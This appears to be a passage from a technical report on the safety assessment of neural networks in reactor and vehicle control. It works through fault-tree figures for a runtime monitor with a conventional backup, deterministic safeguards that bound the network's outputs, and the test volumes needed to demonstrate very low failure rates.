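Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, in *An approach to modeling postulated software common cause failures*, use another method for programs with different designs. They use BAHAMAS to infer shared failures from the development work the programs have in common. A version for networks would have to trace shared data, and it would still be limited by how little development records reveal about a network's errors.

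Engineers could replace the scores with measured overlap by running both networks on the same simulated demands and counting how often they fail together. This takes many runs when failures are rare, but it avoids guessing how much protection a different architecture provides.

### Adding a monitor and a backup to the fault tree

Suppose the network in the illustrative fault tree has a $p$ of 0.01 and a runtime monitor checks its estimates. If the monitor rejects one, a conventional backup takes over and raises the second pump's speed by a preset amount.

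The network's branch of the tree can now fail in three ways. The monitor may accept a dangerous error, it may catch the error but the backup fails, or it may reject good estimates and the backup fails. If the monitor misses a share $u$ of dangerous errors and needlessly rejects a share $r$ of good transients, and the backup fails with probability $b$, the branch fails with probability

$$p\,u + p\,(1-u)\,b + (1-p)\,r\,b$$

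The table uses $r = 0.1$ and $b = 0.001$. The second pump and the sensor still add 0.0015 to the control function's failure probability.

| Share of dangerous errors missed, $u$ | Network's branch | Whole control function | Fuel damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor or backup | 0.01 | 0.0115 | 1.15 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 0.0017 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 50% | 0.0051 | 0.0066 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100% | 0.0101 | 0.0116 | 1.16 × 10⁻⁷ |

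With a good monitor, fuel damage becomes almost seven times less frequent. A monitor that misses every dangerous error is slightly worse than no monitor, because its false alarms switch control to a backup that sometimes fails.

The analyst must measure $u$ on the inputs where this network errs. Suppose engineers test the monitor with drifting sensors and extreme temperatures, and it catches 99 percent of them. They might enter 0.01 for $u$. But if half of the network's dangerous errors happen when the second pump responds late and the readings look familiar, a monitor that compares readings with the training data will accept those errors. The true $u$ is then at least 0.5, and fuel damage is almost four times as frequent as calculated. If $g(x)$ equals 1 when the monitor accepts the output on input $x$, the term the fault tree needs is

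$$p\,u = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x)\,g(x)$$

This has the same form as the failure probability of two channels. A monitor trained on the network's training data is likely to fail on the same inputs as the network.

Testing the network and monitor together takes as many trials as testing a single component of the same reliability. Showing that the monitor lets a dangerous error through in fewer than one in 10,000 transients takes about 30,000 transients in which it lets none through. The 1.2 percent limit from the DARE test is higher than the unmonitored network's $p$ in this example.

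Sharing sensors between the monitor and the shutdown system can remove the monitor's benefit. If the plenum thermometer fault that disables the shutdown signal also gives the monitor a false reading, fuel damage still happens about 10⁻⁵ times a year.

### Claiming nothing for the network

One approach is to design the plant so that the network's reliability hardly matters. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest pairing AI with the simplest technology that can prevent unknown failures from causing harm. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, argues that the safety claim can rest on the traditional systems if the AI is confined and something else guards against the consequences. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, proposes parallel deterministic systems called "Guardian Angels", such as a reactor protection system, which take over as risk rises.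 Because these conventional systems provide safety, the learned component can be used to improve efficiency.

In the EBR-II example, suppose a conventional rule always speeds up the second pump by a safe minimum when the first slows down, and the network can only add to that speed. A low estimate from the network can then no longer prevent cooling. If the rule fails once in 1,000 demands, the control function fails with probability 0.0015 + 0.001, or 0.0025, and fuel damage happens 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ times a year. That is close to the result with a very good monitor, and engineers don't need to test the network's accuracy to achieve it. They must still show that the highest speed the network can request is harmless and that the rule does not depend on the network's sensors.

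Existing plants already rely on this principle for conventional software. In *Common Cause Failure Evaluation of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added a four-division digital trip system to a generic model of a pressurised-water reactor. The probability that the reactor fails to trip fell from 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. Control rods that jam from a common cause account for 95 percent of the new figure, and no software failure appears among the listed combinations of failures. Yet in the 2022 estimates for a similar system, software failures that disable all bistable or all logic processors have a total probability of about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, almost 150 times the probability that the reactor fails to trip. That probability is presumably lower because there are other ways to trip the reactor, such as a diverse protection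 system and the operators.

Adelard points out that tighter limits on a network's output make the safety argument easier but the network less useful. If every output in the permitted range is safe, a random number generator restricted to that range would be just as safe, so the plant's owner must also show that the network is worth having.

Supporters of this position also need a failure rate for the network more often than they suggest. A plant can do without one only if every possible network output is harmless. If the network can create a dangerous situation that the protection system has to handle, the accident frequency is the number of such situations per year times the protection system's failure probability of 0.0001. To keep accidents below 10⁻⁶ a year, the network may cause no more than one such situation per century. Showing that takes about 300 years of simulated or real operation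 without one, which is feasible in a simulator and far easier than showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Valiaveedu accepts that numbers are needed alongside his Guardian Angels. For a fixed network, he proposes recording a separate failure probability, with its own uncertainty distribution, for each range of inputs. His example table is empty, but engineers could fill it in using the simulation methods already available for small networks.

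### When there is nothing simpler to fall back on

Limits and backups work best when a simple program can recognise danger and the system can easily reach a safe state, as a reactor usually can by shutting down. No simple program can do the job of a network that detects pedestrians in camera images. Adelard observes that if a conventional program could find the right output for every input, engineers would install that program instead. A conventional backup is therefore often unavailable, and control is more likely to pass to a person. Limiting the outputs does not help much either, because "brake" and "drive on" are both normal commands and each can be dangerous at the wrong moment.

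People are an uncertain backup, as the Tempe accident and the remote assistant's mistake in Austin showed. Bye asks whether operators who spend long periods only monitoring will keep the skill to intervene. He still wants humans in the loop, but the fault tree must then include the probability that they fail to act in time.

The three regulators acknowledge that conventional technology cannot always prevent the consequences of an AI failure. Where it cannot, they expect that using AI would require developing and clearly demonstrating ways to verify that it is reliable. Bye notes that 94 percent correct answers may satisfy AI engineers, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. He also holds that a new technology does not change the requirements, and that probabilistic risk assessment must still determine how safe the plant is.

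Adelard considers that a high failure rate may be acceptable for tasks whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, as when a conventional simulation tests a plan before anyone carries it out. In driving, a radar that reacts to any large object ahead could prevent some collisions without identifying the object, but it could not detect whether a school bus has its stop arms out.

Where no such check exists, the network's failures lead directly to accidents. Suppose a car has to brake for a pedestrian 1,000 times a year, and the regulator accepts one collision per 1,000 years. The network can miss a pedestrian for too long in at most one encounter in a million. Demonstrating this takes about three million encounters without such a miss. Adding a second network that shares half of the first one's failures would relax the limit only to two in a million for each network.
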